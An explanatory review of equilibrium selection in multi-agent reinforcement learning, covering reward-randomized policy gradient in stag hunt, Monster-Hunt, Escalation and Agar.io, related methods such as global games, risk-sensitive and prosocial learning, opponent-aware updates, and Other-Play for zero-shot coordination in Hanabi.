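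A pair of policies that is stable under altered rewards may not be an equilibrium of the original game. Agents trained on Monster-Hunt with weights (5, 0, 5) have no reason to eat apples or to avoid meeting the monster alone, which carries a 2-point penalty in the original game. Fine-tuning can teach them to stay together and pick up an apple on the way. However, some of Tang and colleagues' runs with weights (5, 0, 2) needed no fine-tuning.

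Fine-tuning in the original game removes behaviour that is unstable there. For example, two players can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with altered payoffs, and that pair will get the highest total score in step 4. But when the pair is fine-tuned with the original payoffs, policy gradient leads both players to defect, which is the only equilibrium. RPG can therefore find a better equilibrium only if the original game has one.

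Fine-tuning reaches a better equilibrium only if the selected pair starts inside that equilibrium's basin. Suppose an altered stag hunt leaves both players choosing Stag with probability 0.9, perhaps because training stopped early. With the standard payoffs, each earns 2.62 on average, compared with 1 at Hare-Hare, so step 4 selects this pair over one that always plays Hare. But 0.9 is below the balance point of 11/12, so both gradients are −0.2 and fine-tuning takes the players to Hare-Hare. Fine-tuning all N pairs before choosing between them would avoid this mistake but require more computation.

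The riskiness of the original game therefore matters again during fine-tuning. With a penalty of −100 for hunting alone, the balance point is 101/102, so fine-tuning preserves Stag only if the pair already plays it more than 99% of the time. This problem does not arise in Theorem 2, where players learn to choose Stag with probability exactly 1. Neural networks usually keep some randomness, and Tang and colleagues encourage it during training with an entropy bonus. An agent that makes the wrong move 1% of the time will do so at least once in about 40% of 50-step episodes, which may be enough to make its partner play safe.

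### One policy for all the weights

Training a separate pair for every draw takes a lot of compute. A single policy that receives w as an input and learns to behave differently for each value would take less. Tang and colleagues tried this in Agar.io, drawing a new w at the start of each episode. Training was very unstable, and the policy behaved almost the same whichever w it received.

They attribute the failure to on-policy learning, in which each update uses only games played by the current policy. They think this makes the learner concentrate on the reward weights that make high rewards easy to get and neglect the rest. RPG trains a separate policy for each set of weights, so the policies don't compete for the same parameters.

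Later work on simulated driving shows that the more efficient design can work with on-policy learning. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) trains one policy to control every vehicle, using PPO and a single pool of on-policy data. Each vehicle receives new reward weights in each episode, and the policy observes them.

Random rewards do not by themselves guarantee varied behaviour, so Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a similar policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and measured whether the weights changed how it drove. They drew the weight on each vehicle's collision penalty uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Pairs of vehicles with both weights below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions. In 49% of collisions, at least one vehicle had a weight below 0.1, compared with the 19% expected if the weights made no difference.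 The weight on the penalty for leaving the road had a more limited effect, because vehicles with weights above 0.25 all avoided the edge equally well.

The behaviour of this kind of policy can also be changed after training. *TerraZero* (2026) describes steering a trained driver by adjusting its weights, without retraining. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gets three types of traffic agent from one network by fixing a ten-number input at different values.

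But these results don't show that one policy can learn several equilibria. A driver can become slightly more careful as its collision penalty rises, and it benefits from this whatever the other drivers do. Switching from Hare to Stag helps a player only if its partner switches too, so a policy that receives w would have to learn an abrupt change in both players' behaviour at some value of w.

The amount of training may also matter. Sisask and colleagues used at least 4,096 parallel environments, and even their smaller data set amounted to 57 years of driving. Tang and colleagues used 128 parallel games of Agar.io. Repeating the Agar.io experiment at the larger scale would help show whether the failure came from too little experience or from the difficulty of fitting several equilibria into one policy.

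## What reward randomization found in grid worlds and Agar.io

Tang and colleagues tested RPG on four games: a repeated stag hunt, two games on a small grid, and a two-player version of Agar.io. In all four, cooperation earns a high reward but is risky because the partner may not cooperate. They ran each experiment with three random seeds, so small differences between averages mean little.

### The repeated stag hunt

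In the simplest test, two players play the stag hunt for ten rounds with standard payoffs, except for a penalty of −50 for hunting the stag alone. Ordinary policy gradient ended with a joint reward of 20.00, which is what two players get if both choose Hare in every round. Tang and colleagues also trained a pair with the payoffs (4, 0, 0, 0), which reward players only for catching the stag together. That pair reached a joint reward of 74.76 out of a possible 80.

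The altered payoffs remove the difficulty because Stag never yields less than Hare, whatever the partner does. The balance point drops from 51/52 to 0, and both players drift towards Stag from almost any start. The pair also coordinated very reliably. With the original payoffs, a round in which only one player hunts the stag earns the pair 55 points less than a joint catch, so an average of 74.76 would mean fewer than one such round in every ten games.

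However, (4, 0, 0, 0) looks like it was chosen by someone who knew the answer, because a uniform random draw would almost never give three payoffs of exactly zero. The experiment shows that a suitable altered game exists and that training on it works, but it doesn't measure how many random draws a search would need to find one. The best evidence on that is the 3/8 success rate calculated for the one-round game.

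### Monster-Hunt

In Monster-Hunt, agents gain 5 points each for catching the monster together. An agent gains 2 points for eating an apple and loses 2 for meeting the monster alone. The monster always moves towards the nearest agent. Whenever an agent eats an apple or meets the monster, the apple or monster reappears at a random place.

A rough calculation shows why agents trained with ordinary policy gradient end up collecting apples instead of hunting the monster. Meeting the monster is better than avoiding it only if the partner is in the same cell more than 2/7 of the time (about 29%). A partner that wanders at random over 25 cells is there about 4% of the time, so an agent loses about 1.7 points on average per early encounter. Agents therefore learn to avoid the monster before they learn to stay together.

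Tang and colleagues compared RPG with six baselines:

- ordinary policy gradient
- policy gradient with the two agents' rewards shared
- a population of ordinary runs, keeping the best
- policy gradient with a bonus for visiting rarely seen states
- MAVEN, which makes a team explore by committing to a shared random signal for a whole episode
- DIAYN, which trains a set of policies to behave in recognizably different ways

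The comparison with DIAYN is the most informative because Tang and colleagues gave it the same selection and fine-tuning stages as RPG, so the two methods differed mainly in where the variety came from. RPG reached a clearly higher payoff than all six baselines, which suggests that variety alone is not enough. DIAYN rewards agents for being different in any way, while random event weights push them towards behaviour that involves monsters and apples.

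The randomization stage produced two cooperative strategies. In one, the agents walk to a corner, stand in the same cell and wait for the monster to come. In the other, they meet, then go after the monster together, which earns more because the agents and the monster move toward each other.

Agents that cooperate by waiting in a corner catch the monster less often than they would in the centre. If the monster reappears in a random cell and moves one cell per step, it needs about 4.2 steps on average to reach a corner, 3.3 to reach the middle of an edge, and 2.5 to reach the centre. In a 50-step episode, agents would catch it about 12 times in a corner and 20 times in the centre. Agents probably choose corners because they are easy to agree on. An agent can reach one by repeating two moves until it hits the walls, without keeping track of its partner.

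No single set of weights was reliably best. Training with the weights (5, 0, 2) often produced the corner strategy and occasionally the active hunt. Fine-tuning the selected pair on the original rewards then produced the active hunt.

### Escalation

Escalation also takes place on a five-by-five grid, with one lit cell. When both agents step on the light, each earns 1 point and the light moves to a neighbouring cell. If only one agent steps on it, that agent loses 0.9L points, where L is the number of steps the two have cooperated so far. An agent deserted after L steps of cooperation therefore keeps only 0.1L of the L points it earned.

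The game has an equilibrium for each length of cooperation. Suppose both agents plan to follow the light for L steps and then leave together. An agent that leaves earlier gives up the remaining points, and an agent that stays longer stands on the light alone and incurs the penalty, so neither gains by changing its plan.

Longer cooperation needs more trust. Counting only the next step, following the light is worthwhile if the partner will also follow it with probability above 0.9L/(1 + 0.9L). After ten steps of cooperation that is 90%, and after forty it is 97%. (Expected points from later steps lower these figures somewhat.)

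Tang and colleagues described the reward with two features, one for stepping on the light together and one for the growing penalty, so the original weights are (1, −0.9). Different weights led to different lengths of cooperation. With (1, 0), which drops the penalty, the agents learned the best strategy, following the light throughout, and needed no fine-tuning. As in the repeated stag hunt, the successful weights remove the one term that makes cooperation risky. Tang and colleagues plotted a selection of weights, so their plot shows the variety of outcomes but not how often a random draw produces each one.

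### Agar.io

Agar.io is a much larger game. A player controls one or more round cells and gains mass by eating smaller cells, but larger cells move more slowly. A player can also split a large cell in two. The experimental version has two learning players and small scripted cells that run away when a player approaches. The scripted cells move faster than the players, so a player hunting alone struggles to catch them, but two players can surround them. Players who hunt together have to stay close to each other, which gives the larger one a chance to eat the smaller one for a big immediate reward.

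In this game, players trained with ordinary policy gradient first learned to hunt, sometimes side by side. Then one happened to eat the other and was rewarded for it, which made the policies more aggressive. In the end, the players kept apart and hunted alone.

Tang and colleagues used two versions of the rules, both of which award x points for eating mass x. In the standard setting, a player that loses mass x also loses x points, while in the aggressive setting there is no penalty for losing mass. The reward weights controlled how much a player earns for eating its partner and how far the players share their rewards, from not at all to completely. Both weights bear directly on betrayal, so the researchers had already identified it as the problem when they chose these features.

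The table gives the average reward for one player.

| | One ordinary run | Best of several ordinary runs | RPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard setting** | 1.08 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| **Aggressive setting** | 3.55 | 3.3 | 8.9 |

In the standard setting, most of the improvement comes from running ordinary training several times and keeping the best result, which raises the reward from 1.08 to 3.8. RPG adds another 0.5, but its best pair from the randomization stage also scored 3.8 before fine-tuning. RPG's final advantage of 13%, averaged over three seeds, is weak evidence that randomizing rewards works better than randomizing seeds here. Four or five ordinary restarts were enough to find something almost as good, which suggests that the cooperative strategy's basin is not especially small in this game.

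RPG made a real difference in the aggressive setting, where it earned about 2.7 times as much as ordinary training. Keeping the best of several ordinary runs gave no improvement over a single run (the slightly lower figure is presumably noise), so nearly all ordinary runs seem to reach the same outcome. The stag hunt analysis predicts this pattern for a very small basin, where changing the payoffs helps but trying new starting points doesn't.

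The figure of 8.9 needs careful interpretation, though, because hunting isn't the only source of reward in this setting. A player who eats part of the other gains points, and the other loses none. Two of the strategies found during randomization use this.

In the first, which Tang and colleagues call Sacrifice, one player lets the other eat it. This happened when the players shared their rewards completely and eating the partner kept its full value. If a player of mass x is eaten in this aggressive setting, its partner earns x and the eaten player loses nothing, so each gets x/2 after sharing. Being eaten becomes the easiest way to score. Under the standard rules, the eaten player would lose x and each would get (x − x)/2 = 0, so sharing would remove the incentive to attack without adding a reason to be eaten.

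Sacrifice also makes it harder for the pair to learn anything better, because a player that has lost all its mass is out of the game and can't practise surrounding the scripted cells with its partner. The strategy makes little sense in the original game, where the eaten player gets none of its partner's reward. More generally, reward sharing trains each player to increase the total, which may lead to behaviour that nobody wanted.

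In the second strategy, Perpetual, the players take turns giving up mass to each other. If 10 units of mass change hands five times, the players collect 50 points between them without catching any scripted cells. The strategy works as much because of a gap in the scoring rule as because of trust between the players.

### Whether these strategies are equilibria

Tang and colleagues infer the equilibria in their larger games from how the trained agents behave. Fine-tuning gives some further support, because a pair that keeps its strategy through millions of steps of training on the original rewards is at least stable against small changes to either policy. But an equilibrium also has to withstand large changes, such as one player switching to a completely different plan. Tang and colleagues did not test for this by freezing one policy and searching for the partner policy that earns the most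 against it.

In Monster-Hunt, freezing one agent's policy leaves the other with an ordinary single-agent problem with fewer than 10 million arrangements of the grid. If the frozen policy depends only on the current arrangement, a computer can find the exact best response by working backwards from the last step of the episode.

The corner strategy is not an exact equilibrium if the agents do nothing but wait. Suppose the monster has just reappeared on the far side of the grid and there is an apple next to the corner. One agent can step out, eat the apple and be back two steps later, well before the monster arrives, gaining 2 points and losing nothing. Zhou and colleagues class waiting in a corner as a Nash equilibrium, but it would be more accurate to say that the decision to cooperate is stable, though an agent can still improve the details of its policy.

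Computing an exact best response in Agar.io is infeasible, but training a new player against a frozen one would give a lower bound on how much a player can gain by switching strategies. This test would be most interesting for the perpetual strategy, because a player whose partner keeps offering it mass might do better by eating the partner whole, particularly near the end of an episode, when there are no more exchanges to lose.

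### An agent that adapts to its partner

The different strategies can also serve as training partners. An agent that always trains with the same partner learns a fixed response, so it hunts the monster even when a new partner won't help. Tang and colleagues therefore trained a single adaptive agent against a range of policies from the randomization stage. To do well, it has to infer a partner's strategy from the partner's moves.

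In the repeated stag hunt, the adaptive agent learned a form of tit-for-tat, copying its partner's move from the previous round. This makes sense when the agent is unsure about its partner, since it maintains cooperation with a partner who hunts the stag and limits the damage with one who doesn't.

For Monster-Hunt, Tang and colleagues trained an adaptive agent with four partner policies and tested it with four others, all eight of which had been trained with different weights. Each set had the same four types of partner: one that heads for the monster regardless, one that heads for the monster but avoids the other agent, one that hunts with the other agent, and one that eats only apples. The adaptive agent mostly ate apples when paired with the apple eater, hunted with the others, and rarely met the monster alone.

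Results varied widely between runs. Against some of the held-out partners, the standard deviation of the number of joint catches was larger than the average. Since a count can't be negative, one of the three runs must have made more than half of all the catches, and the other two did much worse. The test was also limited to familiar types of partner, because the agent had trained with an example of each type, though not with the held-out policies themselves.

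The Agar.io test was harder in one respect, because the partner changed halfway through the episode. The adaptive agent had trained with one cooperative and one competitive player in the standard setting. In the test, it played first with an unseen player of one kind, then with an unseen player of the other. Tang and colleagues compared its reward in the second half with that of agents specialized for one kind of partner, and describe it as close to the better specialist's.

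This is good evidence that the agent responds to its partner's current behavior and not only to its first impression. But the experiment used only one training partner of each kind, so it gives little evidence about partners who fall somewhere in between. The main text and the appendix are also inconsistent about which reward weights produced the cooperative players and which the competitive ones, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to settle that first.

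### Later comparisons

Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct comparison in 2022, when they introduced Reward-Switching Policy Optimization (RSPO), which trains policies one after another and pushes each to differ from those before it. Over 20 rounds of Monster-Hunt, RPG found the apple-eating, corner and active-hunting strategies, and RSPO found those three plus waiting at an edge. Ordinary policy gradient with restarts found only apple-eating, and MAVEN found the corner strategy but not active hunting. In Escalation, RPG was the only baseline that found any cooperative equilibrium. RSPO learned to cooperate throughout the game on its second round, and found an average of 7.7 different equilibria in ten rounds. Unlike RPG, it did this without anyone specifying which events matter.

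These results confirm the original findings on both grid games, but not independently, since Yi Wu is an author of both papers. Wu also co-wrote *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023), which measures the distance between the situations that two policies visit. It compares its method with Reward-Switching Policy Optimization but not with RPG. Its results in simulated football are still relevant because they again show how well plain restarts can do. In a small scenario with three attackers, four ordinary runs found 2.7 distinct strategies on average, compared with 3.0 for the new method and 2.0 for Reward-Switching Policy Optimization. But in a larger counter-attack scenario, the ordinary runs found 1.7 and the best version of the new method found 3.3.

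More recent work has reused the games more than the algorithm. *VS-Bench* (2025) uses Monster-Hunt, with the original payoffs, to test models that take both images and text as input. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a different algorithm with the same initials as RPG and does not include reward randomization among its baselines.

*Learning Generalizable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Decentralized Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (Liu, Guo and Fang, 2022) raised the penalties in both grid games. An agent that meets the monster alone loses 10 points instead of 2, and the penalty in Escalation is 1.5L, so a deserted agent ends up worse off than if it had never cooperated. The agents, which give extra weight to an action's best possible results when choosing what to try, learned to cooperate in both games without any change to the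 rewards during training. A follow-up, *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (2023), reports stable cooperation in Monster-Hunt in under 25,000 time steps. Its agents learned to stay together and wait for the monster, which earns less than hunting it actively. Liu and colleagues did not run RPG on the harsher games, so it is unclear which approach would handle the higher risk better.

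## Other ways to change which equilibrium is reached

Liu and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate without any change to their rewards, so learners can get out of Hare-Hare even when the payoffs stay the same. Researchers have also changed what players know about the payoffs, how reliably they pick the better action, how they judge risk, whose payoffs they care about, and how they update. Most of these changes push learners towards one equilibrium, whereas reward randomization produces several to choose from afterwards.

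### Slight uncertainty about payoffs

In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a family of games, and each player observes them with a small private error. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved that in games with two players and two actions each, only the risk-dominant outcome remains as the error shrinks to zero.

To see why, suppose that anyone who chooses Stag gets a bonus x, whatever their partner does. Stag then gives 4 + x if the partner also chooses Stag and −10 + x if the partner chooses Hare, while Hare still gives 3 and 1 in those two cases. The standard game has x = 0. If x is below −1, Hare is better whatever the partner does, and if x is above 11, Stag is always better. Between these values, both equilibria exist.

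Now let x come from a wide range, and let each player see it with a small error:

1. A player who sees a value clearly below −1 chooses Hare.
2. A player who sees −1 thinks the partner is equally likely to have seen a lower value or a higher one. The partner therefore plays Hare with a probability of at least 1/2. Against such a partner, Stag earns at most x − 5 more than Hare on average, which is −6 here, so this player chooses Hare too.
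3. Players now know that others choose Hare up to a value slightly above −1, and the same reasoning applies to someone who sees that value. Each round extends the range a little further, for as long as x − 5 is negative.
4. The same argument runs downwards from 11, where Stag becomes the better choice regardless of the partner. It also stops at 5.

Players end up choosing Stag above 5 and Hare below it. At x = 5, a player loses 6 by deviating alone from either equilibrium, so risk dominance switches from Hare to Stag there. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give a simpler investment game with the same structure. Investing is better above 1 and worse below 0, whatever the other player does, and the cutoff is again halfway between, at 1/2.

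The standard game, at x = 0, is well inside the Hare range. A player there may be almost certain that x is close to 0 and that both would gain by hunting the stag, but still choose Hare because of doubt about what the partner saw, what the partner thinks the player saw, and so on. This chain of doubts eventually reaches a value of x at which someone would certainly choose Hare. A smaller observation error makes the chain longer, but it still ends in the same place.

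*Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* proves that, with more players and actions, a single outcome still survives in a broad class of games where players have more reason to raise their own actions when others do. But that outcome may depend on fine details of how the errors are distributed, unless the payoffs meet further conditions.

### Rare mistakes

Mistakes in play can have a similar effect. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which successful actions spread, but players occasionally switch actions at random. Peyton Young published a related analysis of conventions the same year. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not fall to zero as the probability of mistakes approaches zero.

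*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) uses a model in which one randomly chosen player at a time reconsiders its action. The player nearly always picks the best response to the current population, but occasionally picks the other action by mistake. The stable equilibrium can be found mostly by counting these mistakes.

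With 100 players and the standard payoffs, Stag is the best response only while more than 11/12 of the population, or at least 92 players, hunts the stag. If everyone hunts, nine mistakes leave 91 hunters, who then have a reason to switch to Hare, whereas if everyone plays Hare, it takes 92 mistakes to give anyone a reason to hunt. Hare-Hare is therefore the stable equilibrium by a wide margin.

This theory predicts that a population starting at Stag will abandon it in the long run, but Stag could last for the whole of a realistic experiment. If players make mistakes 1% of the time, the population takes about 17 million revisions on average to leave Stag. For a population at Hare, the number of revisions needed to leave has 173 digits.

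The result also assumes that mistakes are equally likely at both equilibria. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, players hold beliefs about one another, test these beliefs against what they observe, and try new beliefs at random, more often when their payoffs are low. If all players respond to low payoffs in the same way, the long-run outcome is the approximate equilibrium that gives the worst-off player the most.

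In the stag hunt, players might explore once in ten periods when they earn 1 at Hare-Hare, but only once in 10,000 when they earn 4 at Stag-Stag, so they disturb the better outcome far less often. Noise can therefore favour either the safe equilibrium or the better one, depending on when players make mistakes.

### Noisy choice

Players can also choose imperfectly all the time, picking better actions more often than worse ones. In a quantal response equilibrium, proposed by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey in 1995, each player responds in this way to the other's noisy choices. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, called logit, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff) and λ measures how precisely the player chooses.

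In the standard stag hunt, both players then choose Stag with the same probability p, which must satisfy

p = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(12p − 11)))

At λ = 0, payoffs have no influence, so p is 1/2. As λ rises to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, p falls to 33%, 13% and 0.4%. Each value of λ has only one solution until about 5.1, when two more appear close to p = 0.98. One of them approaches Stag-Stag as λ grows further. By the time the new solutions appear, players who began by choosing at random and slowly became more precise are almost certain to choose Hare. Leonardos and Piliouras's agents followed this path as their exploration faded.

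Gonzales and colleagues combine noisy choice with risk aversion to obtain a unique solution that changes smoothly with the payoffs. With Nash equilibria, an arbitrarily small change in estimated payoffs can abruptly change which equilibrium is selected, which is a problem for learners because their estimates always contain some error. The group's algorithm was competitive with Nash-based methods in self-play and substantially more robust in cross-play. A single predictable solution helps agents that trained separately, but researchers learn little from it about the game's other possible outcomes.

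### Attitudes to risk

Mohammadi and colleagues also vary how players judge uncertain payoffs. They replace the expected value of a random payoff R with the entropic risk measure:

(1/β) log E[e^(βR)]

Here E means the average over what the partner might do. When β is positive, high payoffs get extra weight and the player is risk-seeking. When β is negative, low payoffs get extra weight and the player is risk-averse. As β approaches zero, the measure becomes the ordinary average. In the letters of the stag hunt table, the balance point becomes

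θ* = (e^(βd) − e^(βc)) / (e^(βa) − e^(βb) + e^(βd) − e^(βc))

The next table applies this to 100 players with the standard payoffs and counts mistakes as before.

| β | Balance point | Mistakes to leave Stag | Mistakes to leave Hare | Stable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.963 | 4 | 97 | Hare |
| 0 | 0.917 | 9 | 92 | Hare |
| 0.2 | 0.729 | 28 | 73 | Hare |
| 0.5 | 0.361 | 64 | 37 | Stag |
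| 1 | 0.073 | 93 | 8 | Stag |

The switch comes at β ≈ 0.38, but this value depends on the units and would be 0.038 if every payoff were ten times as large. Every stag hunt has such a switching point, because Stag offers the best possible payoff while Hare has the better worst case. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that risk attitude makes no difference in large populations when one equilibrium is better on both counts.

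A risk-seeking player can do badly if its partner isn't also risk-seeking. At β = 1, a player chooses Stag even when it expects the partner to join just 10% of the time, although Stag then averages −8.6 points and Hare averages 1.2. Two such players will soon be catching stags together, but one paired with a committed hare hunter will lose 10 points a round until it expects the partner to join less than about 7% of the time and switches to Hare.

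Each value of β usually selects one equilibrium, but a researcher could find several by running separate populations with different values. Mohammadi and colleagues give an example with four actions and three equilibria in which players choose the same action and would lose by switching. In large populations, β above 0.23 selects the equilibrium that pays 10, while β below −0.35 selects one that pays 5 but whose action guarantees at least 2. This search can separate equilibria only if they differ in payoff or risk. In the driving game they don't, so the balance point stays at 1/2 for every β.

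### Sharing rewards

Peysakhovich and Lerer changed what an agent cares about. A prosocial agent maximizes (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's, so α = 0 is selfish and α = 1/2 gives both rewards equal weight. Its balance point is

θ* = (d − c − α(b − c))/(a + d − b − c)

With the standard payoffs, this is (11 − 13α)/12. Sharing makes Stag easier to learn whenever b is greater than c, meaning that a hare hunter earns more than a partner who hunts the stag. This is true in every stag hunt. A prosocial agent gains less by abandoning a partner who is hunting the stag, because the partner's loss lowers its own reward. It also loses less by hunting the stag alone, because it shares the reward for the partner's hare.

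At α = 1/2, the balance point drops from 11/12 to 3/8. If both players share equally, gradient flow from a uniformly random start reaches Stag-Stag with probability 72%, compared with 1.4% for two selfish players. It also reaches Stag-Stag when both players start at 0.5. Equal sharing brings the balance point below 1/2 in every stag hunt, however severe the penalty for hunting alone, because the two players then have identical rewards and Stag-Stag gives them more than Hare-Hare.

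Making only one player prosocial helps less than making both prosocial. If only one player weights both rewards equally, the chance of reaching Stag-Stag from a random start is 25%, and a pair that starts by playing Stag with probability 0.5 still ends at Hare-Hare. A single prosocial agent can guarantee Stag-Stag only if α, the weight it puts on its partner's reward, is at least 11/13. Stag is then better for it whatever the partner does, and a selfish partner learns to play Stag too. But such an agent weights its partner's reward at least 5.5 times as heavily as its own. Peysakhovich and Lerer used only α = 0 and α = 1/2 in their experiments. They note that an agent with α up to 1/2 accepts a loss only if doing so raises the total reward, while a more selfless agent may learn a policy that is bad for itself and for the pair.

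Their own matrix experiments used a milder game, in which hunting together gave a reward of 2 and foraging always gave 1, and one prosocial agent was almost as effective as two. In groups of five, making one agent prosocial greatly improved coordination when that agent was at the centre and the other four played only with it, but had little influence when all five played one another.

Sharing rewards failed in a game where five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5 and receive a multiple of the group's lowest effort, minus the cost of their own effort. Even when all five agents were prosocial and the multiple was high, they coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium. If the other four choose at random, an agent that raises its effort from 4 to 5 increases the lowest effort only once in 1,296 rounds on average. Sharing reduces the weight an agent gives to its own cost but doesn't change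 that probability.

In the grid games, the outcome also depends on early experience. In Harvest, agents can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives both agents 2 points. One prosocial agent helped, because untrained agents often came across mature plants by accident and quickly learned that waiting was better. In the grid version of the stag hunt, one prosocial agent made little difference. The stag chases the nearer agent, which usually meets it alone, so even a prosocial agent learns to keep away.

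Outside the stag hunt, sharing rewards can make outcomes worse. A selfish partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a prisoner's dilemma, and in Tang and colleagues' Agar.io experiment, one player learned under full sharing to let the other eat it. Peysakhovich and Lerer add that including a partner's rewards makes the learning signal noisier, which may slow training, and that sharing is a mistake if the partner can't adapt.

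Sharing rewards equally amounts to training on the payoffs (4, −3.5, −3.5, 1), which reward randomization might also draw. With equal sharing, however, someone chooses these payoffs in advance, knowing that both players prefer the same equilibrium.

### Taking the partner's learning into account

An ordinary policy-gradient learner treats its partner as fixed during each update, whereas an opponent-aware learner accounts for how its behaviour will change what the partner learns next. Shcherbinin and colleagues tested this idea with Meta-MAPG, a 2021 algorithm that adds one gradient correction for the agent's own future learning and another for its partner's.

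A version that looks one update ahead shows why this favours Stag. When player 1 raises θ₁, its probability of choosing Stag, player 2's gradient rises by 12 times as much. Player 1 benefits if player 2 then hunts more often, at a rate of 2 + 12θ₁. If player 1 expects its partner to take a step of size η, its own gradient becomes

12θ₂ − 11 + 12η(2 + 12θ₁)

When both players start at 0.5, this is −5 + 96η. It is positive if η is above about 0.05, so the player moves towards Stag even though Hare currently gives a higher reward.

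Only the correction for the partner's learning improved the results in the experiments. Shcherbinin and colleagues ran each version on their stag hunt with 100 seeds. Ordinary policy gradient and the version that corrected only for the agent's own learning both reached Stag-Stag 27% of the time. The version that corrected only for the partner's learning reached it 42% of the time, the same as the full algorithm. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the partner correction raised the success rate from 8% to 32%.

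The correction enlarged the Stag basin from 27.0% to 42.6% of the grid of starting points. The points that switched from Hare to Stag lay along the old boundary, and none switched the other way. Scaling up the ordinary updates to the size of the corrected ones had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the direction of the corrected updates. A stronger correction enlarged the basin further, to 62.8% at the highest strength tested, but many starting points still led to Hare.

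The theory requires agents to phase out the correction once they are inside the right basin. At an equilibrium, the ordinary gradient and the correction for an agent's own learning are both zero, but the correction for the partner's learning generally isn't. If the correction stays on, the agents settle at a nearby point where it cancels the ordinary gradient. That point usually isn't an equilibrium of the original game, because a player could gain by changing its policy. Once the correction fades, ordinary policy gradient takes the agents to the equilibrium.

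Phasing out the correction made no measurable difference in the stag hunt. Of 80 runs, 33 reached Stag-Stag with the correction left on and 34 with it phased out. This game probably can't reveal the problem that phasing out is meant to prevent, because at Stag-Stag both players already choose Stag with probability 1 and the correction only pushes them further toward Stag. A game whose equilibrium requires players to randomize would be a better test.

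Results with neural networks were weak. In Overcooked's Forced Coordination layout, 25 runs with the partner correction averaged a final score of 4.77, compared with 3.10 for ordinary training. The median was zero for every method, and one run that scored 117 accounts for nearly all of the 4.77 average. When the researchers phased out the correction at a fixed time, none of the 25 runs learned the task. Phasing it out helps only if the agents have already entered the right basin, which is hard to detect with neural networks.

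### Selecting one equilibrium or finding several

Global games and reward randomization both draw payoffs at random, and in the stag hunt with a bonus x they have the same cutoff, x = 5. If both agents start with a 0.5 probability of playing Stag and train with one fixed value of x, they learn Stag when x is above 5 and Hare when x is below 5. But a pair that has thoroughly learned Stag at x = 8 will keep playing it when RPG returns the pair to the standard game, where x = 0. Players in a global game, who have no such training, choose Hare at x = 0 after considering what a partner with slightly different information would do.

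Reward randomization relies on large changes to the payoffs, and both players need to train on the same altered version for the whole run. If each player instead received its own slightly different payoffs in every episode, they would be playing a global game.

Reward randomization also benefits from using separate runs. A single population that makes rare mistakes will eventually visit both equilibria, but it may stay at Hare for longer than any experiment could last. Reward randomization starts a new run for each reward function it draws and keeps every pair of policies it trains, including pairs that training on the original game would hardly ever produce.

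If researchers already know what makes an equilibrium good, a targeted change such as reward sharing can take less computation than a random search. Agents that have never met can also benefit from a shared selection rule. If they all follow risk dominance, they will choose the same equilibrium without communicating, though it may be a poor one. If two research groups instead each generate a list of equilibria, they could pick different ones, and their agents could fail to coordinate.

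None of these methods helps two separately trained drivers agree on a side of the road. Left and right are equally safe and give the same reward, and sharing rewards changes nothing because the drivers' rewards are already identical. Training repeatedly from random starts would find both conventions, but a driver who knows both still has to guess which one the other will use.

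## Conventions in Hanabi: why separately trained agents fail together

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that, unlike the driving game, gives strangers a safe alternative. Two players simultaneously choose one of three actions, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
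|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pair that trains together does best if both players choose action 1 or both choose action 2, so its self-play score is 2. The random seed determines which action the pair learns. If half of all runs learn action 1 and half learn action 2, players from different runs match half the time and score 2. Otherwise they score −2, so the average cross-play score is 0. Action 3 gives a score of 1 whatever the partner does, so it is the best choice with a partner from another run. But training only to raise a pair's own score favors actions 1 and 2, because matching on either one gives the pair a higher score than action 3.

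### The same failure in Hanabi

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* measured this gap in Hanabi with 12 agents, three random seeds for each of four network designs. All of them learned with the simplified action decoder (SAD), then the best reinforcement learning method for the game. They averaged 23.97 points out of 25 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

The agents failed together because they interpreted hints differently. One agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean that it should play its second card. Bellemare had already reported in *A Cooperative Benchmark*, a post announcing the Hanabi research software, that self-play agents' scores fell from near-perfect to near-zero when they played with other partners.

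### Other-Play: relabelling the game at random

Other-Play stops agents from relying on choices that a stranger could equally well make differently. It uses the game's symmetries, which are relabellings of states, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping actions 1 and 2 is a symmetry of the three-action game. In Hanabi, any reordering of the five colours is a symmetry, which gives 120 in total.

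Training works as follows:

1. Researchers list the symmetries of the game.
2. At the start of each episode, each player receives its own relabelling, drawn at random.
3. Each player sees and acts in its relabelled version of the game. One player's red may be the other's blue.
4. The policy updates on the resulting score, as in self-play.

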